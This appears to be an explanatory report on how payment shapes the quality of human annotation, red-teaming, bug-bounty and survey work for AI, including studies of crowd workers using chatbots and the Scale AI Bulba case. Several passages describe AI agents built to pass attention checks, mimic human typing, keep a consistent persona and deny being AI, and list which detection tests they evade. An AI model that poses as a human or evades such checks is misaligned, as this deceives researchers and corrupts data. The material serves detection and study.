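# Paying People to Test and Rate AI Systems: Low-Quality Contributions and How Incentives Shape Them

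## How payment can draw in contributors who know little

AI companies and the researchers who test AI systems pay outsiders for a great deal of work. Some rate a chatbot's answers or write exam questions for it. Others try to trick it into misbehaving, or report security holes in the hope of a reward. Payment attracts more people than goodwill alone would, but it can also attract people who know little about the question or don't much care whether their answer is right. Someone then has to sort their work from the rest.

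Much of this labour goes into large language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Annotation means the labels, ratings or written answers that people produce to train or evaluate a model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms. In one, the annotator writes a good answer to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like it (supervised fine-tuning). In the other, the annotator reads two model answers to the same prompt and marks the better one (a preference comparison). A developer can use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much people would like them, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. Careless annotation can therefore affect the finished model. Outsiders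 also supply questions and votes for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, where bad contributions distort the scores.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find and fix its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in wargames. AI companies use salaried staff and invited experts, but also people with no training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a model behave badly, and more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked chatbots at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Companies use what red-teamers find to make systems safer and to build further tests. For example, red-teamers found prompts that got past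 the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an image generator. OpenAI then had its GPT-4 model write many similar prompts and used the enlarged set as an automatic test (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a confirmed flaw. Software companies have run them since the early 2000s, and several AI developers now do too. Flaws in an AI system include more than coding mistakes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts as a flaw any conditions or behaviour that let the system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even an unwritten policy.

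### Four sources of bad submissions

The simplest cause of low-quality contributions is lack of knowledge. A tester who works hard and in good faith but knows no chemistry cannot tell a working recipe for a poison from a garbled one. Crowdworkers who take red-teaming jobs by the task often start with less expertise than professionals, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), though they can gain it over time. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more and more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is, because the models can reason about harder subjects.

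Low effort looks similar to lack of knowledge from the outside. In one of Liu and colleagues' models, an annotator making a comparison is either committed, and gives a label that follows real human preferences, or uncommitted, and in effect flips a coin. The payer can't see which, and can't judge an annotator from a single odd label, because sensible people disagree about which of two answers is better.

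Some contributors also give the task to an AI model and submit its output without checking it. Beginners do this because they cannot check the output, but experts do it too. In Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Ross McKerchar, head of information security at the security company Sophos, blamed a surge of poor bounty reports partly on amateurs and partly on experienced researchers who were "sometimes getting led on by the agents". He also pointed to developers who had automated the whole process, from scanning to submission.

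Deliberate gaming is different, because it often takes skill. The contributor understands the payment rule and supplies what it rewards, which may not be what the payer wanted. An able researcher who splits one flaw into five reports to collect five rewards is gaming the scheme, even if every report is true. Gaming can be cruder on paid annotation platforms. Liu and colleagues quote a worker who had earned almost $2,000 on one such platform, Outlier, and complained of people who "tried to cheat and scam the system".

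From here on, "uninformed contributor" means someone whose submission carries little or no information about the question asked, through lack of knowledge, lack of effort or unchecked use of a model. Honesty is a separate matter, since an uninformed contributor may be honest and an expert may cheat. The cause affects the remedy, because a bonus for accuracy can make a lazy annotator try harder but can't quickly teach an annotator chemistry. The cause matters much less to whoever has to read the submissions. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, observed in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that worthless reports have the same net effect whether people or AI wrote them.

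### The entry condition

Whether any of these people turn up depends on what they can expect to gain. Let *s* be the participation payment, meaning money or another benefit that a person gets for taking part, whatever the quality of the contribution. Let *b* be the reward on acceptance, *p* the person's chance of acceptance, and *c* the cost of submitting, including whatever the person could have earned in the same hours. Someone who cares only about the expected gain takes part if

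*s* + *p*·*b* > *c*

Economists often use versions of this condition. In the contract that Liu and colleagues study, the annotator gets a base salary plus a bonus for passing a quality test, and signs only if doing so is at least as good as declining. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) applies the same condition to scientific journals, with *s* set to zero. There, an author submits only if the value of publication times the chance of acceptance exceeds the trouble of submitting.

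Suppose a company pays $500 for each confirmed flaw and nothing for other reports. Ten informed people each have a 50% chance of finding a real flaw, and each spends $60 worth of time on a report. Another 500 people are uninformed, and each has a 2% chance of being right. Assume for now that the company's checkers never make a mistake.

An informed person expects $250 for $60 of work and enters. An uninformed person expects $10, and stays out if writing a plausible report costs them $40. The company then receives ten reports, of which about five hold up, so the valid share, the fraction of submissions found to be correct or useful when checked, is 50%. If an AI model does the drafting and the cost to the uninformed drops to $2, all 500 enter, even though the prize is the same and nobody has become less honest.

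| Invented scheme | Uninformed person's expected pay | Uninformed person's cost | Who enters | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 on acceptance only | $10 | $40 | 10 informed | 50% (5 of 10) |
| Same rule, AI drafting | $10 | $2 | all 510 | about 3% (15 of 510) |
| $35 for taking part added, no AI | $45 | $40 | all 510 | about 3% (15 of 510) |

A flat payment of $35 also draws in uninformed people, even without AI, because it raises their expected pay from $10 to $45. The informed people would have taken part anyway, and they receive only $350 of the $17,850 that the company spends on flat payments.

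The number of valid reports tripled, from five to fifteen. Whether that is worth it depends on the price of checking. If each check costs $50, a valid report costs the company $600 when only informed people take part, which covers the $500 reward and two checks. Each extra valid report from the crowd costs $3,000, because the company has to check fifty reports to find it. That may be a good price for finding a flaw that could do serious harm, but it is far too much for one more variant of a known trick. Real contributors don't fall into two groups with identical costs, so in practice the number of poor reports would rise gradually.

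### Cheap attempts and imperfect checking

Paying only for accepted reports gives a company less protection against bad work when reports cost little to send. If each report costs the sender $2 and has a 2% chance of earning $500, it brings in $8 on average after costs. A person who sends a hundred reports can therefore expect to make about $800 without any relevant knowledge. Their income depends on how many reports they send, much as it would if the company paid a small fee for each.

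Mistakes in checking make this worse. In the earlier example of the $40 report, with no AI and no flat payment, suppose the checkers wrongly accept one worthless report in ten. An uninformed person's chance of a reward rises from 2% to nearly 12%. That chance is worth $59, so all 500 uninformed people enter. The company then pays about 49 rewards, totaling roughly $24,500, for worthless reports.

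Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, give a general model of how noisy evaluation affects who applies for research grants. When evaluation is noisier, an applicant's chances depend less on merit, so more weak applicants find it worth applying. They tested this at the European Research Council, which had changed its rule for dividing money between fields, and found that a one standard deviation increase in evaluation noise led to a 0.4 standard deviation increase in applications. The effect should go in the same direction for a bounty open to anyone, but its size may differ because grant applicants are trained researchers.

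Hiring experts does not eliminate noise either. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, where two independent panels reached different verdicts on about a quarter of the papers.

The best evidence on what happens when drafting becomes easy comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which studied written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, an application tailored one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Employers were right to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted success on the job. After language models spread, tailoring helped much less, and among the workers hired it no longer predicted a finished job. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which applications carry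 no information. Employers in that market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, estimated on data from before language models spread, but the mechanism is the same as in the invented bounty. The effort of writing a decent application had been keeping weak candidates from passing as strong ones.

### Who pays for the checking

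Someone who submits a bad report to a bug bounty does almost none of the work of exposing it. Triage, the first sorting of submissions, falls to the company's engineers, the staff of a bounty platform or, for free software, often volunteers. A false report that took two minutes to generate can take an expert hours to disprove, which leaves less time for real flaws.

Journals, which rely on unpaid reviewers, show where this can lead. Bergstrom and Gross describe a loop in which more submissions force editors to overwork their good reviewers or recruit worse ones, reviews become less accurate, and more authors submit as a result. They doubt the loop would continue until everybody submits everything, but it amplifies any initial rise in submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) adds that reviewers can withdraw. In its mathematical model, reviewers give time according to how much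 good they expect it to do. As research becomes easier to produce and weak researchers can imitate strong ones, reviewers expect to do less good and offer less time. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor uses the available reviewers optimally. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would not cause this harm. The model is theoretical, with no data to support the size of the effect, but it correctly traces the problem to the difficulty of judging quality.

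Recipients can shift some of the burden back to the sender. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's bug bounty page) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). A long form speeds up triage, but it also raises *c* for everyone. Among the people they consulted, reporters wanted short forms and recipients wanted detail. Now that language models can fill in forms, a long one may put off a busy expert more than a careless beginner. A refundable deposit raises the cost of a bad report more selectively.

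Sometimes nobody checks annotators' work. Liu and colleagues describe a system that relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert review, while the engineers who later use the labels usually treat them as correct. When nobody checks, the payer saves the cost of doing so, but the errors go into the model.

### The case for paying

Removing payment would not solve the problem. If *s* and *b* are both zero, the only people who take part are those who find it rewarding in itself, out of curiosity, conviction or the wish for a line on a CV. Some of them are excellent, but informed people tend to have other uses for their time. Galdin and Silbert find modest support for this in data from Freelancer.com, where they estimate a correlation of 0.19 between a worker's ability and the worker's cost of taking on a job. Bergstrom and Gross make the related point that because journals don't pay reviewers,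 they can't raise the wage to attract more when reviewers run short, as an employer ordinarily would.

Unpaid programmes also select for people who can afford to work for free. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies have compensated outside experts in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars" (API credits are free use of a model through its programming interface). A tenured professor can accept that more easily than a night-shift nurse who knows what patients type into a chatbot. This can seriously affect the data. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes a dilemma for surveys and online ratings: without a reward, few people answer and they may not be representative, but a reward for answering attracts people who don't try to be accurate.

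Red-teaming deserves pay. Red-teamers spend their days imagining what a harasser or a trafficker would ask an AI system for and then reading the system's responses. Gillespie and colleagues compare the strain to that of content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Ahmad and colleagues list fair compensation among the steps that reduce the harm to testers.

*Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) analyses contests in which people decide whether to enter and how hard to work. It proves that moving prize money into a subsidy for entry does not improve the best contribution, though it may improve the average one. A small entry fee, passed on to the winner, can do better than free entry. This suggests more caution about flat payments in a bounty, where one excellent report may be worth the whole budget, than in annotation, where every label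 counts. But the model assumes that all contributors are equally able and that the organiser ranks entries without error, so it does not cover contributors who know less than others or bad entries that are accepted by mistake.

Choosing between a larger reward and a flat payment is harder when contributors differ in ability. Suppose, in the invented bounty with perfect checking and no AI, that the informed people's time is worth $300, so an expected $250 is no longer enough to attract them. If the company raised the reward to $650, they would take part, and the uninformed would still stay away because they would expect only $13 for time worth $40. But half of the informed people would do $300 worth of honest work and receive nothing. Adding a flat $60 to the old reward would treat them better, but it would also attract the 500 uninformed people, unless the company could tell who was informed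 before it paid.

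## Crowd workers who let a language model do the task

To keep out uninformed contributors, a payer must at least know whether a person did the work. For written tasks, this became hard to tell soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known early measurement comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace that paid people small sums for small tasks. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) hired 44 MTurk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words, at $1 a summary.

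A chatbot can easily do this task, which people find tedious. Two of the researchers had also given it to MTurk workers for a 2019 paper on how information gets lost as people pass it on, so they had summaries that people had certainly written without ChatGPT. They took 128 of these, along with the 16 original abstracts, and had ChatGPT write 320 more summaries from the workers' instructions. Then they trained a small program, called a classifier, to tell the human writing from ChatGPT's. It was right 99% of the time on texts it had not seen. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

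The new workers produced 46 distinct summaries. The classifier rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The widely quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider because there were so few summaries, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

The task page recorded what workers typed and pasted, which provided a check on the classifier. Workers typed five summaries entirely in the box, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. They pasted text into the other 41, but this alone was weak evidence that they had used a language model, because they often pasted phrases from the abstract. However, 13 of these summaries shared very little text with the abstract, so the words had come from somewhere else. The classifier labeled ten of those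 13 as synthetic.

This is decent evidence about one task on one platform in one month, but it doesn't carry over easily to other paid work. Someone who only has to click on the better of two short answers saves little by consulting a chatbot, so the rate of chatbot use for preference comparisons could be far lower. It could also be higher where the answers are long and the subject is hard.

### Asking workers not to, and getting in their way

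The same group, with more colleagues, next ran the task on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers and employed one of the new authors. In Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 168 Prolific workers did the summarising task in July 2023 with no instructions about AI, and about a third of the summaries looked synthetic. The researchers then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Each worker got no request, a hint ("in your own words") or a direct request not to use a language model. Each saw the abstract as ordinary text, as an image that they couldn't copy, or with copying and pasting disabled.

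| Estimated AI use | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The hint had no detectable effect. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the rate of language model use by a little over 40%. Each version had only about 80 workers, so differences between neighbouring versions mean little, but the overall decline is clear and also appeared in what workers admitted afterwards.

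Those admissions were a poor measure of how many workers used a language model, though. Thirty-one workers revealed that they had used one by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from the ChatGPT web page, but only 11 of them admitted it when asked.

AI use did not make the summaries worse in the ordinary sense. Those that the classifier marked as synthetic kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, against 31% for the human ones, and the 2019 paper had found that keyword retention tracks people's ratings of quality. The synthetic summaries were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, against 27% for the human ones. Among summaries that appeared to be human, those from workers who had received the direct request kept about 6% fewer keywords. Perhaps some people who would have used ChatGPT wrote a hasty summary instead. If so, a payer who bans AI may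 get some human work that was done reluctantly.

### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Later estimates range from under 1% to over 80%, mostly because researchers have counted different things on different platforms. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) is based on a survey of Prolific participants, 34% of whom reported using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. The share of people who use AI this way may be much larger than the share of answers that AI writes.

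For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected participants of using AI if they both copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. On the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk met at least one of these criteria.

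Both groups had approval rates above 98% from earlier jobs, so a high approval rate did not screen out MTurk workers who used a model. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who used one, and with about 50 people per group the 8% is four people, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the platforms. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together. The researcher Leib Litman had traced much supposed bot traffic to people abroad with little English, who traded worker accounts on Facebook and swapped tips on getting into surveys (Association for Psychological Science, *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*). A chatbot would be very useful to such workers.

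Most of these people still filled in the form themselves. Xu and Malkin found no sign in their survey data of browser agents, which are programs that open a web page and fill in the form on their own. Such agents were not yet widely available when they ran the survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the alarm over AI in surveys conflates three things: a person who gets help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains an account on a survey platform without a person. Rothschild used to advise Prolific and one of his co-authors works there, but the distinction is useful and explains much of the disagreement over numbers.

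AI agents that answer surveys on their own seem to have been rare in early 2026. Prolific funded a study, led by its employee Andrew Gordon, of about 5,200 responses from 13 survey companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of responses at twelve of the companies and around 16% at the thirteenth, MTurk. The flagged answers looked more like the output of older scripted bots because their quality was low. When Gordon's team had chatbots take the survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

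An independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), found more signs of AI use. It gave the same survey to respondents from seven platforms and to 211 people whom research assistants watched in person. The share who failed at least one of five AI tests was 6% on Prolific, 14% on Clickworker, 20% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. These figures can include people who didn't use an agent, because someone who looked up an answer or pasted one in could also fail. The rate on Prolific was not reliably different from the in-person rate.

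Amazon closed MTurk on 30 September 2026. It cited only a routine assessment of its services in the notice quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

None of these studies varied the hourly rate, so they don't show whether more people would do their own work if they were paid better. A longer survey at the same hourly rate did not increase AI use in Xu and Malkin's sample. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered experiment with about 3,000 Prolific participants that bears on the question. It is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

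### Checks that no longer work

For years researchers relied on attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. These catch people who click at random but not workers who use a language model, because the model processes the full text of each question.

The demonstration that drew the most attention is Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model with a prompt of about 500 words. For each run, the agent received an invented person's age, income, education and politics, and it used its earlier answers to stay consistent. It took 20 published attention checks 300 times each and made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts. On a question that instructed humans to type 17 and language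 models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks such as reciting the US Constitution that are easy for a model but nearly impossible for most people, so completing one suggests that the respondent is a model. It typed its written answers letter by letter, with typos and corrections.

Rothschild and colleagues object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than getting onto a good platform and staying there, since platforms verify identities and look for odd patterns across many surveys. They are right that Westwood didn't test this, but his result does show that attention checks no longer work as a test of whether a respondent is human.

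Several other checks have gone the same way, or nearly:

- **Speed.** Payers used to throw out people who finished too fast. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference could be chance.
- **Confession.** Nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups admitted to using AI, including the people whose pasting gave them away.
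- **Pictures of text.** Showing a task as an image helped in 2023. Chatbots can now read a screenshot, as *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* points out.
- **Blocking paste.** When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for 51 MTurk workers, at least 27.5% still seemed to use a model, and nearly 14% had apparently tampered with the page's recording script. Another 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.
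- **Hidden instructions.** Some researchers put white text on a white background, which software reads and people don't. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a survey in which 1.6% of participants obligingly wrote the planted word "hazelnut". A few others who had passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

Comprehension questions can still catch workers who use a chatbot for only part of a task. The leading chatbots all answered Xu and Malkin's questions correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin guess that these people pasted in a chatbot's written answers, then clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them.

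Agents sometimes refuse the work. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times because the consent form asked for real people's answers. Anthropic's Claude often completed the basic version but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for no AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version in seven of 30 attempts. Claude and Perplexity nearly always disclosed AI use when the survey asked whether an AI had helped. A plain request is therefore worth including, although whether it works depends on how developers have trained their agents and what users tell them. Zhang and colleagues instructed their agents not to admit to being AI, and their list of useful tests does not include asking about AI use.

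### What still catches agents, and for how long

Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests on their in-person group and on a range of agents. Five were useful, in that they caught many agents and almost no people. The best was a set of typing measurements that detected text entered too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. It flagged nobody in the in-person group and every agent that worked alone on general instructions. The other four were a reverse shibboleth in several parts, two kinds of hidden instruction and Google's reCAPTCHA. The researchers also adapted Westwood's prompt, and agents running it alone were caught every time. However, they ran it in other agents, not in Westwood's own software, which simulates typing. Westwood has withheld the code, which is another of Rothschild and colleagues' complaints.

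One agent evaded every test it attempted, but its designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on the survey. The designer did not have it attempt reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking the terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for people, and each run cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. Under the entry condition, nobody would do this for the money, because submitting cost six times the reward. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find little reassurance in this because the cost of running agents has been falling fast. They add that operators can learn from every published set of tests which habits their agents should hide. They propose relying on physical signals such as eye movements, but concede that this would drive away some of the people whom online surveys are best at reaching, such as undocumented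 workers, who have good reason to stay off a register.

Platforms can do more than individual payers, since they see the same account across many jobs. In Gordon's study, Prolific's detector identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 people. Those are good results against five known agents, but Prolific has not let outsiders test the tool. Westwood declined to join the study and pointed to the firm's financial stake in the outcome. Prolific also credits researchers with twice what they paid for any participant it flags, which rightly moves the cost of a detected agent onto the company that let it in. But Prolific decides whom to flag, so a more sensitive detector would cost it more money.

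The findings above are about agents. A person who reads a chatbot's answer and types it out in their own words will pass nearly every test described here. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. Even light human help made agents harder to detect. When a person assisted OpenAI's Atlas agent, a third of the runs went undetected.

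### When a model's answer is worse than a person's

A payer may have no reason to object when workers use a language model. If the model's label is more accurate than the worker's, the payer gets a better label for the same money.

Language models are more accurate than crowd workers on many labelling tasks. Early comparisons were unfair to the workers, since they often used old data that the model might have seen in training and compared the model with single, poorly screened workers. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a better comparison in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They had MTurk workers label 3,177 fragments of recent scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Workers had to qualify first, and the researchers removed weak ones during the study. Each fragment got 20 labels through each of two interfaces, and the researchers tried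 eight ways of merging them. The best merged result was 81.5% correct, while OpenAI's GPT-4, working alone, got 83.6%. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its successors are far more capable, so the gap has probably widened on tasks with checkable answers.

Payers who want only correct labels can use a model themselves, openly and more cheaply. When workers use one in secret, payers lose independent judgments. Suppose five people each label an item as safe or unsafe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five instead ask the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time, each label is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 85% of the time, and the payer sees five people in perfect agreement. Three of the five are enough to decide the vote, and if a third of workers use the chatbot, about one panel in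 five will have at least three who do.

Collecting more labels averages out the noise from an annotator who flips a coin, but it doesn't remove a language model's mistakes, because the model repeats them. The usual ways of rewarding good work don't help much either, because a model can answer many golden questions correctly, and payment for agreeing with other workers rewards people who all consulted the same chatbot.

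He and colleagues' experiment shows the benefit of having workers label independently of the model. Combining GPT-4's labels with the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5%, higher than either had achieved alone. The workers were better at recognising findings, while GPT-4 was better at everything else. Combining the labels would not have improved accuracy if the workers had been pasting in GPT-4's answers.

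Other tasks have no correct answer apart from what people think or do. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, repeated a study in which Spanish–English bilinguals chose between *el* and *la* before an English noun in a Spanish sentence. When the Spanish noun was plainly feminine, as with "movie" (*película*), the bilinguals chose *la* 55% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose it 88% of the time. The original study was meant to find out what bilinguals do, so the model was off by 33 percentage points, though Ferrazzo counts this result as the model outperforming the humans.

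Language models can also distort surveys of opinion. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents were much more permissive than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed everyone who failed an AI test. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that AI-written answers were more positive than human ones, particularly when describing social groups. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes in its account of their work that an employer who surveyed staff about discrimination could get a falsely positive picture.

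Preference comparisons are opinions too, so if annotators secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better, the reward model trained on their choices learns the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes it has learned people's. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the model in training, the training reinforces that model's existing preferences, and the developer mistakes them for human feedback. The same thing can happen in evaluation, where a model's own judgments may contribute to its score. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial annotation, since the published rates come from summaries and surveys. Developers also use models as judges on purpose, which is easier to correct for because they know which labels came from a model.

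Payers now need human labels for fewer purposes than they did in 2022. They no longer need a crowd to sort thousands of sentences into five categories, but they still need people to report their own preferences and experiences, catch mistakes that models share, and supply the reference answers used to measure a model's accuracy. For reference answers, a few people whom the payer can vouch for may be more useful than a large anonymous crowd. Zhang and colleagues' 211 in-person participants are an example. Some of the 12 AI tests had failure rates above 16% in this group, and without these participants the researchers could have mistaken a question that people find hard for evidence of a bot.

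## Spam in Scale AI's annotation work for Google

AI developers that want annotators with known skills usually buy their work from a specialist company. Scale AI, founded in 2016 and based in San Francisco, is one of the largest. It recruits freelancers through two platforms, Remotasks and Outlier, and has sold their work to Google, OpenAI, Meta and others. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. That month, Sam Blum reported in the business magazine Inc. that spammers had overrun Bulba Experts, a Scale project for Google, citing internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes the main findings.

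"Bulba" was Scale's name for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. From March 2023 to April 2024, Scale was supposed to provide specialists in various fields to help train it. The work often required an advanced degree, which many of the contributors didn't have. "They just hired everybody who could breathe," said a former contributor. A former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Blum that Scale ran no background checks and did not verify the degrees that clients required.

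Scale described the spam in internal documents as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The description covers low effort, lack of knowledge and use of a chatbot. A reviewer can reject gibberish at a glance but has to know the subject to reject a plausible wrong answer, so gibberish is probably not the most harmful kind of spam.

Former contractors said that Scale often paid spammers anyway because it had too few people to track them down. The queue manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. Some spammers Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. In terms of the entry condition, the spammers' pay was close to a participation payment because it hardly depended on quality. A chatbot could also do the writing, and getting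 caught had few consequences.

Scale's filters were crude. Memos and guidelines told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT. Such general-purpose detectors could be unreliable, as Veselovsky and colleagues had found with a similar one. Neither a country ban nor a detector shows whether an answer is correct or whether its writer knows the subject. A supervised exam would have given Scale better evidence of contributors' knowledge.

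### What may have reached Google

Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said that Blum's story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before anything went to customers. The claim about safeguards could be true even if the contractors were right about the payments, because Scale could have paid for gibberish and then thrown it away. But if Scale had too few people to find the spammers, it probably didn't remove all of the spam, especially the plausible wrong answers.

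The published findings don't show how many submissions came in, what fraction was spam, or how much of the spam Scale delivered. In a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, Blum only asks whether unqualified workers had lowered the quality of Google's data. Landymore goes further and suggests that the spam might help explain the mistakes in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, but there is no evidence for this. To measure the effect, Google would have to train one model with the suspect data and another without it, then compare them.

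Google's behaviour is weak evidence that the damage was limited. It remained a customer for more than a year after the project ended, and stopped working with Scale only when Meta, a direct competitor, bought its stake in Scale. If Google had found serious damage, it would probably have left sooner, though it may never have looked closely enough to find any.

Business Insider separately found 85 Scale documents, totaling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files. This is good evidence that Scale was careless about access, but not that the annotations were bad.

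### Volume, speed and hours

Vendors such as Scale have a financial reason to accept workers quickly. In *How AI training company Mercor, valued at $10B in 2025*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers, as well as former managers, and found that about half a dozen AI companies buy such data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. To win such a contract, a vendor must show that it has plenty of experts available. Arends and Cleary investigated Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka, and found thousands of adverts seeking highly skilled AI tutors without promising them any work. They conclude that these companies use their recruits as collateral to win contracts.

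A recruit can therefore be valuable to a vendor before doing any work. The vendor loses capacity immediately if it turns someone away over an unproven degree, but if it lets them in, any wrong answers that get through harm the client, who may never notice them.

Workers are paid by the hour or by the task and often don't know who the client is. The client's researchers may be the people best able to judge an expert answer, but they receive the data in a batch after it has passed through the vendor's platform and reviewers. They don't meet the workers, who seldom hear what the researchers thought of their answers.

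Paying only for approved work should help, and some platforms do this. According to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, crowdwork platforms pay by the task and only if the client rates the work positively. But this approach depends on competent reviewing, which Scale struggled to provide in another project, Bulba Ice. *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (Inc., 2024) describes how Remotasks offered small-business owners up to $700 for each accepted set of data about their business. Contributors did not know who the client was.

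Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, submitted five datasets. Remotasks accepted three and paid her $2,100. She then produced 37 more in a single weekend, for which she believes it owes her $25,000. Months later, Remotasks rejected all 37 because she had repeated certain questions across submissions, which she says a manager had told her was allowed. Remotasks had offered to pay for each additional dataset, so it was sensible for her to produce many. But although she knew her business very well, 40 datasets about one salon are unlikely to be worth 40 times as much as one.

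One manager was responsible for more than a thousand contributors and thousands of datasets. Scale said that an influx of submissions had slowed its reviews and that it had paid for all eligible data, but several participants dispute this. One of them, who filed a complaint with a US government watchdog, could see no difference between the datasets that Remotasks accepted and those it rejected. Too little reviewing seems to have let spammers get paid in Bulba Experts and left honest contributors waiting for payment in Bulba Ice.

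### Verified accounts for sale

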